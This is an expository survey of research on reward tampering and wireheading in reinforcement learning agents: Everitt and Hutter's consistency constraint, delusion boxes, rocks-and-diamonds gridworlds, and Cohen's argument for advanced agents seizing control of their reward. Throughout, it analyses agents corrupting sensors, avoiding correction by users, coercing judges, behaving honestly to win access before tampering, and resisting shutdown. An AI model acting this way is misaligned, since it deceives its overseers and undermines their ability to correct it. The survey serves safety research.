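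Even a utility agent may want to alter its sensor if doing so raises its utility. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a utility function that assigns each state the reward the sensor would report there, so any state with the sensor fixed at 1 has maximum utility. If the candidate utility functions include ones like this, the agent may have a direct reason to delude itself, although the reason may be too weak to matter if their prior probability is low enough. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter suggest using only candidates that depend little or not at all on the condition of the sensor.

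An agent that maximised the reduced formula directly, with no constraint, would have trouble learning. If it used the same C(u) at every step, it would never learn anything. If it updated C(u) after each reward, its goal would change slightly at each step, and its present goal would give it a reason to stop its later selves from learning. In the extreme case, it might remove its own ability to learn. Armstrong's first agent had the same problem, and didn't ask for guidance because it judged the future by its present values.

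Everitt and Hutter's agent scores states by its later beliefs, so it shouldn't have this reason to resist learning. They argue that the agent will keep learning over time, but their theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open problem.

### Making the two sets of beliefs agree

The constraint is only useful if honest actions pass it. Everitt and Hutter ensure this with Assumption 4, the consistency assumption, which requires B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward in every state where the sensor is honest. Suppose the designer of the chess agent had carelessly set C(u₁) and C(u₂) to 1/2 each. After an honest loss, C(−1 | lost) would be 1/2 while B(−1 | lost) would still be 2/3, so the constraint would forbid an action that involved no tampering.

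So the designer can't choose the two sets of beliefs independently. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from B, which many reinforcement learning agents already have in some form, and calculating C from it. To do this, the designer needs a few states in which the sensor is known to be accurate, which they could find by running or simulating the agent in situations where they are sure it hasn't deluded itself.

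In each of these states, the candidates that assign a given reward must have a combined prior equal to the probability that B gives to that reward. In the lost position, only u₁ assigns −1 and only u₂ assigns 1. If B gives those rewards probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, then C(u₁) must be 2/3 and C(u₂) must be 1/3. The neutral position would not determine the individual priors, because both candidates assign it 0 and the only resulting equation is C(u₁) + C(u₂) = 1.

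With more candidates, the designer solves all the equations together. Let b be the list of B's probabilities for each reward, and c the unknown list of priors. Let M be a table with a row for each reward and a column for each candidate, containing a 1 where the candidate assigns that reward to the state and a 0 elsewhere. Then

b = M · c, with the least-squares solution c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb.

Each additional honest state adds rows to b and M, giving one equation per reward. The number of honest states must therefore be at least the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards. The designer may need more if the candidates often agree.

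The designer may also be able to start from actions that should be safe, such as doing nothing, and use the states they lead to. However the designer finds the honest states, this method works only for a finite set of candidates. Everitt and Hutter don't know what happens if no choice of C matches B exactly, or how large a mismatch the theorem could allow. They consider how to specify C robustly an open question.

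### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the constraint in a simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states, which represented the world apart from the sensor, with one of four delusion functions. The rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. One delusion function left the reward unchanged, one inverted it, one always returned −3, and one always returned 3.

The agent could go to any state it chose. The ten candidate utility functions were made from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and the simpler ones had higher priors. The functions were defined over all 20 states, so they could depend on the condition of the sensor.

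One agent was an ordinary reward maximiser. The other, the constrained value learner, first had to calculate C from B and some states known to be honest. With ten candidates and seven rewards, it needed at least two honest states (10/7, rounded up), and two well-chosen states were enough to recover C to high precision.

This test was favourable because Everitt and Hutter had constructed B from a prior over the same ten functions. That guaranteed that a consistent C existed, so the agent only had to find it. A designer whose agent has learned B from experience wouldn't have that guarantee.

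The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. Under most settings, the constraint allowed the value learner to choose only honest states. An inverted sensor satisfies the constraint only in a state where the agent considers each reward exactly as likely as its negative, and the uneven priors usually prevented that.

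## What does the assumption add to the proof, and does the argument go through?

Theorem 14 shows that the constrained agent gains nothing by shifting its evidence, and the proof doesn't use the deliberate-delusion assumption. But Everitt and Hutter also want the agent to learn what the designer values, which requires its evidence to be true. The learning rule treats the reward received, r, as if it were the reward given, ř. This is sound only if the two are equal, and Assumption 15 supplies that equality.

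The argument does go through, but only with a step that Everitt and Hutter leave unstated, and only if "deliberately" has a particular meaning.

### The argument in steps

1. The agent takes the action with the highest value among the consistency-preserving ones.
2. For these actions, the reward drops out of the value formula (Theorem 14).
3. So the agent has no incentive to delude itself.
4. An agent with no incentive to delude itself doesn't deliberately choose a self-deluding action.
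5. Unless the agent deliberately chooses a self-deluding action, its sensor is honest and r = ř (Assumption 15).
6. So r = ř.
7. The judge always gives the true utility of the state, so applying Bayes' rule to ř is a sound way to learn about u*.
8. So applying Bayes' rule to r is sound too.

Everitt and Hutter go straight from step 3 to step 6. They write that the agent has no incentive to self-delude and that "therefore" r will remain equal to ř, by Assumption 15. But the assumption is about deliberate choices and doesn't mention incentives, so the argument needs something like step 4 to connect the two.

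Step 4 isn't true of maximisers in general. An agent that gains nothing from altering its sensor may also lose nothing. If its two best actions have the same value, maximising value doesn't determine which one it takes. An arbitrary detail of the program might, such as the order in which it lists the options.

The conclusion is also fairly modest, since drawing the right inferences from its rewards doesn't guarantee that the agent will discover u*. In the chess example, the constrained agent goes to the neutral position and sees a 0. It expected a 0 under both candidates, so it still gives u₁ a probability of 2/3. It could have learned which candidate is correct by losing with an honest sensor, but it values that at −1/3.

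### What "deliberately" has to mean

Whether steps 4 and 5 are plausible depends on what counts as deliberate. Here are three possible readings.

| The agent deludes itself deliberately if... | Does step 4 hold? | What Assumption 15 then claims |
|---|---|---|
| it planned the action with its sensor in mind | Not if there are ties | Sensors change only when the agent plans it |
| it selected the action because a changed sensor pays | Yes, by definition | Sensors change only when the agent gains from it |
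| its action caused the change | No, because actions have side effects | Almost nothing |

The argument works only if "deliberately" means that the agent chose the action for the gain it brings, which is also the reading that best fits Everitt and Hutter's footnote. But the assumption then has to rule out every sensor change that brings no gain, including arbitrary choices between equal options, side effects, accidents and interference by other people. If "deliberately" only means that the agent's action caused the change, the assumption is nearly trivial, but step 4 is false.

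Requiring a plan creates a further problem, because an agent may learn to tamper without understanding what it is doing. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. Their definition doesn't require the agent to reason about causes, and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that competence often precedes comprehension. For example, training could gradually teach a robot to bump its reward sensor more often because each bump produces a high reading, even if the robot has no concept of a sensor. If "deliberately" required a plan, Assumption 15 would imply that this robot's sensor is accurate. If it only requires that training selected the behaviour because it raised the observed reward, the assumption implies nothing about the sensor.

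An agent that doesn't want false evidence may still choose an action that produces it for some other reason. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish wanting false data from producing it for other reasons. They consider an agent whose rewards come from a reward predictor, a program that learns from data what to reward. The agent has a direct incentive to corrupt the data if it prefers a corrupting policy because the false data will mislead the predictor into giving high rewards. It has an indirect incentive if it prefers the policy for any other reason. We can tell the two incentives apart by asking how the agent would value a policy with the same actions and observations but different data.

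Theorem 14 removes the direct incentive. An indirect incentive would still defeat step 4, because the agent could choose a self-deluding action for its other effects. Everitt and Hutter consider such self-delusion always undesirable, but mainly dangerous if it reinforces itself, meaning that the corrupt data trains the predictor to keep favouring the policy that corrupts the data. Otherwise the agent will eventually move on to a policy that does not corrupt the data, and people can correct the predictor.

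### Which false sensors pass the check

The constraint does allow some altered sensors. In Example 19 of the 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter return to the chess agent with priors of 2/3 for u₁ and 1/3 for u₂. They state that two altered sensors are consistency-preserving in both the neutral and the lost position. One always reports 0, and the other inverts the reward, swapping −1 and 1. They reason that these sensors preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for each candidate.

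By their own definition, this is right for the neutral position but wrong for the lost one. In the lost position, the agent thinks the judge's verdict will be −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, so an inverted sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. The definition requires these probabilities (B) to match the ones implied by the agent's beliefs about utility (C). Each cell below lists the probabilities of −1, 0 and 1, in that order.

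| Position | Sensor | Priors for u₁ and u₂ | B | C | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Constant 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Inverted | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Lost | Constant 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Lost | Inverted | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Lost | Inverted | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | Yes |

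The error also affects the values in the example. Everitt and Hutter say that losing is worth −1/3 with any of these sensors. But if the agent loses with an inverted sensor, it expects to see a 1 with probability 2/3, after which it would be sure of u₂ and would score the position at 1. It expects a −1 with probability 1/3, and would then score the position at −1. The original value formula gives

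2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3.

That is more than the neutral position's 0, so if the constraint allowed this action, the agent would invert its sensor and lose on purpose. The constraint forbids it, so the theorem is unaffected and only the example needs correcting. The corrected sums also agree with Everitt and Hutter's simulation, in which uneven priors usually ruled out inverted sensors.

More generally, suppose there are finitely many rewards and the agent knows what its sensor does to each one. Then an altered sensor satisfies the assumption only if it shuffles rewards that the agent considers exactly equally likely to be given and leaves every other possible reward unchanged. If two possible rewards produced the same reading, there would be fewer readings than possible rewards, so at least one reward that the agent's beliefs predict would never appear. Each possible reward must therefore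 produce a different reading, and the agent must consider that reading as likely to be given as the reward that produced it. The sensor's effect on impossible rewards doesn't matter.

With priors of 2/3 and 1/3, the constraint alone secures r = ř in the chess example, provided that the agent is right about its sensor. Of the 27 ways to map three rewards to three readings, nine satisfy the constraint in the neutral position and three in the lost position. In each position, the mappings that satisfy it differ only in how they would treat rewards that the judge would never give there.

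This is no longer true with equal priors. An honest loss is worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 1 = 0, and a loss with an inverted sensor and the neutral position are also worth 0. The agent therefore has no reason under either the constraint or the value formula to leave its sensor alone. If it inverts the sensor and loses, the judge gives a −1, the sensor reports a 1, and the agent becomes certain that the designer wanted it to lose. This is the opposite of the truth, and no later reward can correct it. Only Assumption 15 excludes this case.

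Exact ties between priors may be rare, but more importantly, the assumption also rules out sensor damage that the agent doesn't foresee. The constraint compares two sets of the agent's own beliefs. If an action will damage the sensor in a way the agent doesn't foresee, B still describes an accurate sensor and the constraint allows the action, however uneven the priors are.

### Would the agent break a tie in favour of honesty?

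Everitt and Hutter give two reasons to expect the agent to leave its sensor alone even when it has no incentive either way. One is that tampering takes effort the agent could have spent on something else. Suppose an honest plan is worth 0.2, and the same plan with some permitted tampering is worth 0.18 because tampering wastes time. A maximiser will choose the honest plan, and would do so even if the difference were a thousand times smaller. This is a good reply whenever tampering lowers the plan's value.

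However, the model doesn't include this opportunity cost. The chess agent chooses its move and its delusion function together from a list of every combination, so choosing the worst sensor is no harder than choosing the best. In the simulation, too, the agent could go directly to any state. The claim that altering the sensor has an opportunity cost is therefore an empirical one about real sensors. It also assumes that the agent gives up less utility by keeping the sensor intact than by altering it, which is false if the agent's best plan happens to disturb the sensor.

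Their other reason comes from information theory. According to the data processing inequality, altering a signal can never make it more informative. In symbols,

I(u; r) ≤ I(u; ř),

where I measures how many bits of information about the utility function a signal carries on average. Everitt and Hutter expect the agent to prefer better-informed beliefs about utility functions, which would favour the unaltered signal.

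But the two sides of the inequality can be equal. In the lost position with equal priors, an accurate sensor carries 1 bit, because it settles which of two equally likely candidates is right. A sensor stuck at 0 carries no information. An inverted sensor also carries 1 bit, since anyone who knows about the inversion can reverse it. The agent's learning rule doesn't reverse it, so the agent receives all the information but draws the wrong conclusion. The same is true of any other shuffling of equally likely rewards, and these are the only harmful changes the constraint allows when the agent knows how its sensor works. The inequality therefore can't break the tie between an accurate sensor and one that shuffles the rewards in this way.

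Information has no value in a model with only one action, because the agent learns it too late to use it. An agent that acts repeatedly, however, can benefit from accurate observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives an example with three on/off variables. The agent normally sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 at each step if it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees with values it chooses, a simple form of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

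The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance at each step of taking the opposite value. An agent that has learned this pattern and keeps watching can work out the third variable exactly. If it overwrites its view for one step, it can be only 99% sure of its next guess, and it becomes less sure if it keeps overwriting. False observations earn it nothing by themselves, so it is better off watching.

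Hibbard points out an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs to watch. If the 1% chance in his example were zero, watching and not watching would again be equally good. He also acknowledges that he has shown only by example that agents of this kind avoid self-delusion, and hasn't proved it for any broad class. Everitt and colleagues make the same criticism.

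### Utility functions that value the reading

Hibbard proposes that the agent infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, then compute utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He judges their happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. This approach requires a reasonably accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

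Since the sensor is part of the world, a utility function can still favour a high reading. To rule this out, Everitt and Hutter divide the state into the delusion function and everything else, which they call the inner state. If a utility function depends only on the inner state, the delusion function drops out of the value formula, so the agent has no direct reason to change it. The result also holds for the constrained value learner if every candidate utility function meets this condition.

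A function that scores each state by its sensor reading fails this condition. An example for chess is

u₃(s) = d_s(u₁(s)).

An agent that pursued u₃ would value a false 1 for its own sake, which Everitt and Hutter call direct wireheading. They add that functions like u₃ always agree with the reward received, whether or not the sensor is accurate, so no evidence will count against them.

This makes even one false reading dangerous. Suppose the agent gives u₁ a prior of 0.99 and u₃ a prior of 0.01. While the sensor works correctly, both predict the same rewards, so the odds never change. The constraint also stops the agent from setting the sensor to always report 1 and losing, because B(1 | s) would be 1 while C(1 | s) would be 0.01. Now suppose the sensor fails by accident and reports a 1 after a loss. Since u₁ predicted a −1, its probability falls to 0 and the agent becomes certain of u₃.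 If the agent takes these beliefs into another game, it can set the sensor to always report 1 and lose, because u₃ predicts a 1 there. This action passes the check and has the highest possible value, so the constraint no longer prevents it.

So giving functions like u₃ a low prior isn't a reliable safeguard. Everitt and Hutter also suggest leaving such functions out. If altering the sensor never changes any candidate's utility by more than a small amount ε, the agent can gain at most ε from altering it directly. They sketch one way to construct such candidates, by scoring small pieces of the agent's representation of the world and adding up the scores. The sensor then contributes little to the total if it takes up only a small part of the representation. The method also requires the representation to be laid out much like the world, and the designer to care about all parts of the world roughly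 equally. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these conditions are plausible.

### An easy and a hard problem

The alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The easy problem is that an ordinary reward maximiser gains by hacking its reward system. An agent can avoid this by evaluating imagined futures with its current utility function. A future in which it has rewritten that function to report a higher number then scores no higher for it. The hard problem is that the function often has to refer to something like how much a person approves of a plan, which the agent may be able to manipulate.

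Demski illustrates the difficulty with a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If it judges success by what its camera sees, it can play itself a video of a bridge going up. If it judges success by its model of the world instead, the video no longer counts, but the system might learn that "building a bridge" means "whatever the humans labelled as building a bridge". Like u₃, this unwanted definition agrees with all the evidence. Humans supplied the labels, so it always fits them at least as well as the intended definition does. Further examples can't rule it out, because a counterexample would have to be labelled both positive and negative.

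Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the system's hypotheses as well. For instance, they could classify bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms that people can understand, which is itself a hard problem.

Value reinforcement learning faces the hard problem because the agent's goal is whatever the judge's rewards indicate. Theorem 14 rules out one motive for corrupting those rewards, and Assumption 15 is that nothing else will corrupt them.

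The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a different way to remove the motive. Its example is an AI that flags handwritten 9s and learns from people's corrections, and the question is whether the AI would gain from a magic button that rewrites human brains. To ensure that it wouldn't, the post suggests that the AI should plan with a model in which its actions don't affect the corrections, even though they do. Such an AI would have no reason to press the button to get easier corrections. But it also wouldn't treat the damage to its evidence as a reason not to press it, so it might still press it for some other reason, which is the same gap as the one between steps 3 and 4.

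### Other gaps

Theorem 14 covers only a single action, but in a longer game an altered sensor may stay altered. For example, the constraint lets the chess agent invert its sensor in the neutral position, where inversion leaves the reward at 0. If every move from there loses the game and the agent can't repair its sensor in time, the constraint forbids all of them. The agent then has no permitted action, although the theory assumes it always has at least one.

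If B and C match only approximately, the incentive to tamper can return. Suppose the priors are 0.51 for u₁ and 0.49 for u₂, and the designer allows the two probabilities of each reward to differ by up to 0.02. An inverted sensor is then within this tolerance in the lost position. Losing with it is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, compared with 0 for the neutral position and −0.02 for an honest loss. With equal priors these three options would tie, but here the agent has an incentive to tamper and lose.

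The incentive to tamper is small, though. For a single action in one known state, a mismatch can raise the value by at most the sum of |B(r | s) − C(r | s)| · |r| over all rewards, as long as some candidate fits each reward. Here the bound is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The agent would not tamper if doing so meant giving up more value than that, so some approximation may be tolerable where tampering means giving up a lot.

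Everitt and Hutter concede that the agent might delude itself inadvertently, and that someone else might interfere with its sensor. Their example of an inadvertent delusion is the sensor that always reports 0. The corrected sums show that the constraint forbids this sensor in the lost position, and that the sensor is harmless in the neutral position. The inverted sensor with equal priors would have been a better example. Their reply that accidents are unlikely doesn't cover interference by other people, whose aims don't depend on the agent's incentives.

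### A later replacement for "deliberately"

Everitt and colleagues avoid the word in their work on reward tampering. They start from conditions that a user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, will hold. Under these conditions, the reward function should come to match the intended one. The user usually assumes, for example, that the agent won't alter the function's source code or the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

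For example, in one of their simulated grids, an agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, while stepping on certain tiles changes it directly. The conditions are that the agent doesn't avoid the user and doesn't step on those tiles. An observer could check both from the agent's path, without knowing its reasons. Everitt and colleagues use diagrams of cause and effect to study a separate question, whether the agent would gain by breaking the conditions. They caution that such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one is present.

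Their analysis partly supports the 2016 expectation that a value learner would prefer an honest signal. They consider agents that learn the intended reward function directly from data from the user. The only instrumental goal such an agent can have for the data is to make it more informative about that function, provided that the data does not directly affect the rest of the world, the intended rewards do not depend on the data, and the data reveals nothing else about how the world works.

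Even then, the agent might seek information in harmful ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify how the data relates to the intended reward function, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn this from experience. Designers often treat the user's actions as roughly rational attempts to achieve the task, but Everitt and colleagues note that this doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with.

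## How could a highly capable agent break the link, and when would it gain by doing so?

A reward goes through several stages before it reaches an agent, and a capable agent could interfere with any of them. Suppose a camera films the chessboard, a program turns the picture into a score, and a cable carries the score to the agent's memory. A person occasionally checks the results and corrects the program if it has scored a game wrongly. An agent that wanted a 1 after a loss could hold a photograph of a won position in front of the camera, or alter the camera to send a false picture. It could rewrite the scoring program, or change the number in the cable or in memory. It could also trick, bribe or threaten the person.

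Everitt and colleagues divide these methods by what they do to the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. In input tampering, the agent gives an intact program false information. In one of their imagined examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program, its output, or the feedback people use to train it. For instance, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that sets every reward to the maximum.

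Designers may not foresee every way an agent could alter the program. In some versions of Super Mario, a sequence of moves triggers a bug that lets the player run arbitrary code. A capable agent could exploit this bug to set its own score using only the controller's buttons. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) concludes more generally that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the implementation.

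### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues have a version of their diamond-gathering grid for each kind of tampering. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. In the version where the agent can change its reward function, it actually receives

R = θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r · (rocks in the goal area).

At the start, θ_r is 1 and θ_d is −1, the reverse of the intended values. Visiting the user corrects them, and each also has a tile that flips its sign. An optimal reward maximiser sets both to 1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. If it brings in one diamond and two rocks, it receives a reward of 3 at each step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

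An agent can also tamper by avoiding the user, which leaves its reward function unaltered but prevents the user from fixing it. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function and foresees that a different function would change its later behaviour. This agent avoids both the user and the tiles, because a correction would stop it from gathering rocks later.

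In the version with input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and the fake stays in view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

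Fake inputs also hide what is really there, which hurts the agent if it navigates with the same camera. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent has a stronger incentive to tamper, because it can cover that camera and keep its own view clear. Input tampering is also harder to test for, because a designer can test a program on any input they like but can't show a camera every possible state of the world.

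### Which routes are self-delusion?

In the 2016 model, an agent deludes itself when it changes d_s, the function that turns the judge's verdict ř into the reward r that the agent receives. Interfering with the camera, the cable or the memory changes d_s, provided that ř is the verdict on the actual board. But if the judge gives a 1 for a loss because the agent has threatened them, ř itself is 1 instead of −1. The link r = ř still holds and Assumption 15 is true, yet the agent learns that losing is good. Everitt and Hutter exclude this case only by assuming in their model that the judge's verdicts are correct.

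| What the agent alters | Example | Type of tampering | In the 2016 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sensor sees | A photograph in front of the camera | Input | Self-delusion |
| The sensor | A bug in the GPS receiver | Input | Self-delusion |
| The program that computes reward | A software update the agent wrote | Reward function | Self-delusion if a person is the judge, a changed ř if the program is |
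| The stored or transmitted number | A false score in memory | Reward function | Self-delusion |
| The person who judges | A threat or a bribe | Reward function, through feedback | A changed ř |

A designer could therefore secure the whole channel and still leave the agent with a reason to influence the judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses particular concern about this because an agent whose reward depends on a person has an incentive to coerce or harm them. Everitt and colleagues, citing Russell, mention a milder possibility: social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, existing systems already tamper with their judges.

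### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau make tampering as easy as possible by giving agents a "delusion box" that they can reprogram with each action to change anything they observe. These idealised agents consider every computable environment that fits their experience, weight each one by a prior probability, and choose the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could do this, but it lets Ring and Orseau ask what an agent would do if it were not limited by its intelligence.

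They compare four agents that differ mainly in what gives them utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself something predictable |
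| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

The case of the reinforcement learning agent is a short calculation. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than P · 1. Not using it is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

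P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is 0.83 if honest behaviour earns 0.8 on average, and 0.56 if it earns 0.2. An agent that already expected a perfect reward would have no reason to use the box.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step it has to wait. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach its goal in the real world, but three observations would look like success. The box is then worth trying once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%. This agent's goal is defined by its observations, so false observations satisfy it completely. An agent like Hibbard's, which computes utility from its model of the world, would not count them as success.

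The prediction-seeking agent has a similar motive, because constant observations are easier to predict than the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that surprise it. It prefers real ones because it learns nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself. It is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers would expect, though it has no particular reason to do anything useful with what it learns.

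Ring and Orseau describe their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. They assume the agent has already explored enough to consider the box as likely as the argument needs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly concerns a version that knows its true environment from the start, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They argue only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally.

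They next put the agent's own program in the environment, where other things can rewrite it. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. Once the box supplies a constant reward of 1, the agent can lose reward only by losing its program. The optimal reward maximiser therefore acts exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. It can still watch for threats because it needs to falsify only the reward, not its other observations.

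The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box stops them from seeing danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the box. Their argument that a reward maximiser becomes a survival agent covers only an optimal agent in a special case, but they think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to become one too.

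### When tampering pays

The delusion box is free and always works, whereas real tampering would take time and might fail. Suppose that work pays w per step, and that tampering takes c unpaid steps, succeeds with probability p, and then pays 1 per step. If it fails, the agent gets nothing more, perhaps because the designer shuts it down. Over T steps,

work is worth w · T, and tampering is worth p · (T − c).

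Let w be 0.8, c be 10 and p be 0.9. Over 100 steps, tampering is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 and work is worth 80, so the agent gains by tampering. Over 50 steps, tampering is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 and work is worth 40, so it doesn't. The two are equal when

T = p · c / (p − w) = 9 / 0.1 = 90 steps.

If p is no higher than w, the agent never gains by tampering, however long it has. A more capable agent is likely to tamper successfully more often and in less time, but it may also be better at its job.

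| Agent | Pay for work (w) | Steps to tamper (c) | Chance of success (p) | Tampering pays beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 10 | 0.9 | 90 steps |
| Better at tampering | 0.8 | 2 | 0.99 | About 10 steps |
| Better at its job | 0.95 | 10 | 0.9 | Never |
| Better at both | 0.95 | 2 | 0.99 | About 50 steps |

So capability doesn't automatically make tampering attractive. That also depends on whether the agent's skill at tampering grows faster than its skill at the task, and on how much reward the task leaves to be gained. The worst case is a hard task with a low maximum reward for honest work, because even a highly capable agent can't earn as much by doing the task as by tampering.

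The penalty for failure also affects when tampering is worthwhile. If the original agent could go back to work after a failed attempt, it would gain by tampering beyond about 54 steps instead of 90. Designers can also raise c and lower p by isolating or encrypting the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to keep up with agents' capabilities indefinitely.

An agent that would gain by tampering may still work honestly for a while. Suppose the original agent has 100 steps and could raise its chance of successful tampering to 0.95 by first working for five steps, perhaps because good work earns it more access. Its expected reward from waiting is then 5 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 85 = 84.75, compared with 81 from tampering at once. A record of honest work is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no incentive to tamper.

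### The message and what it refers to

All these calculations assume that the agent values a false 1 as much as a genuine one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would, even if the designer meant the reward to represent something in the world.

Their thought experiment removes the problem of misjudgement. A magic box has a screen that shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is. A camera points at the screen, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect this reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

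- The screen hypothesis: the reward is the number on the screen.
- The camera hypothesis: the reward is the number the camera sees.

Michael Cohen calls the screen hypothesis the distal model and the camera hypothesis the proximal model. As long as nothing has come between the screen and the camera, both predict every past reward perfectly. The agent can test them by holding a card in front of the camera. If the screen shows 0.6 and the card shows 1, the agent receives a 1, which refutes the screen hypothesis. No experiment of this kind can count against the camera hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that learns its goal from a signal may conclude that the goal is the signal itself, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

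In the 2016 model's terms, the number on the screen is ř and the number that reaches the agent is r. Cohen described the same ambiguity in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). An agent might suppose that its reward is what the operator gives, or what the computer has stored, and both would be accurate if nobody had tampered with the memory. An unbroken link between ř and r during training is therefore no protection, because it leaves the agent free to adopt either hypothesis.

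The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen explains the first five in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test.
3. It doesn't start out with a very strong bias towards the screen hypothesis.
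4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. It is possible for an agent to secure lasting control over its reward.
6. An advanced agent can probably defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

To support the first assumption, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To score well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns reward. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

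Whether the third assumption holds depends on the task. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates chess and could be made to report a win. An agent that can only move pieces would also have difficulty testing the second hypothesis. For an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

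A long future makes even an unlikely hypothesis worth testing. The agent in the table that is better at tampering still earns 0.8 for work. If it loses one step's reward by testing, then with 100 steps it gains from the test when it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 5%. With a million steps, a probability of about four in a million is enough. A bias towards the screen hypothesis would therefore have to be extremely strong to stop a patient agent from checking.

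A designer might try to create such a bias by holding up cards during training and pressing a button to mark the rewards on them as false. Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis fits the new evidence as well as the screen hypothesis does, but it is slightly more complicated, and Cohen would like to see research on whether many such steps could add up to a sufficient bias.

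Under the fifth and sixth assumptions, tampering leads to catastrophe. If the agent merely covered the camera or overwrote its own memory, people would notice and switch it off, so Cohen doesn't think such easier forms of tampering would satisfy it. To keep its reward high for millions of years, it would have to prevent all interference, and it would value even raising its chance of success from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. They argue that the magic box is only an illustration and that, given their assumptions, the same flaw affects any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback.

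### Would a trained agent want the reward?

An agent may correctly believe that the camera determines its reward and still not care about the reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward generally shapes a trained agent without becoming its goal.

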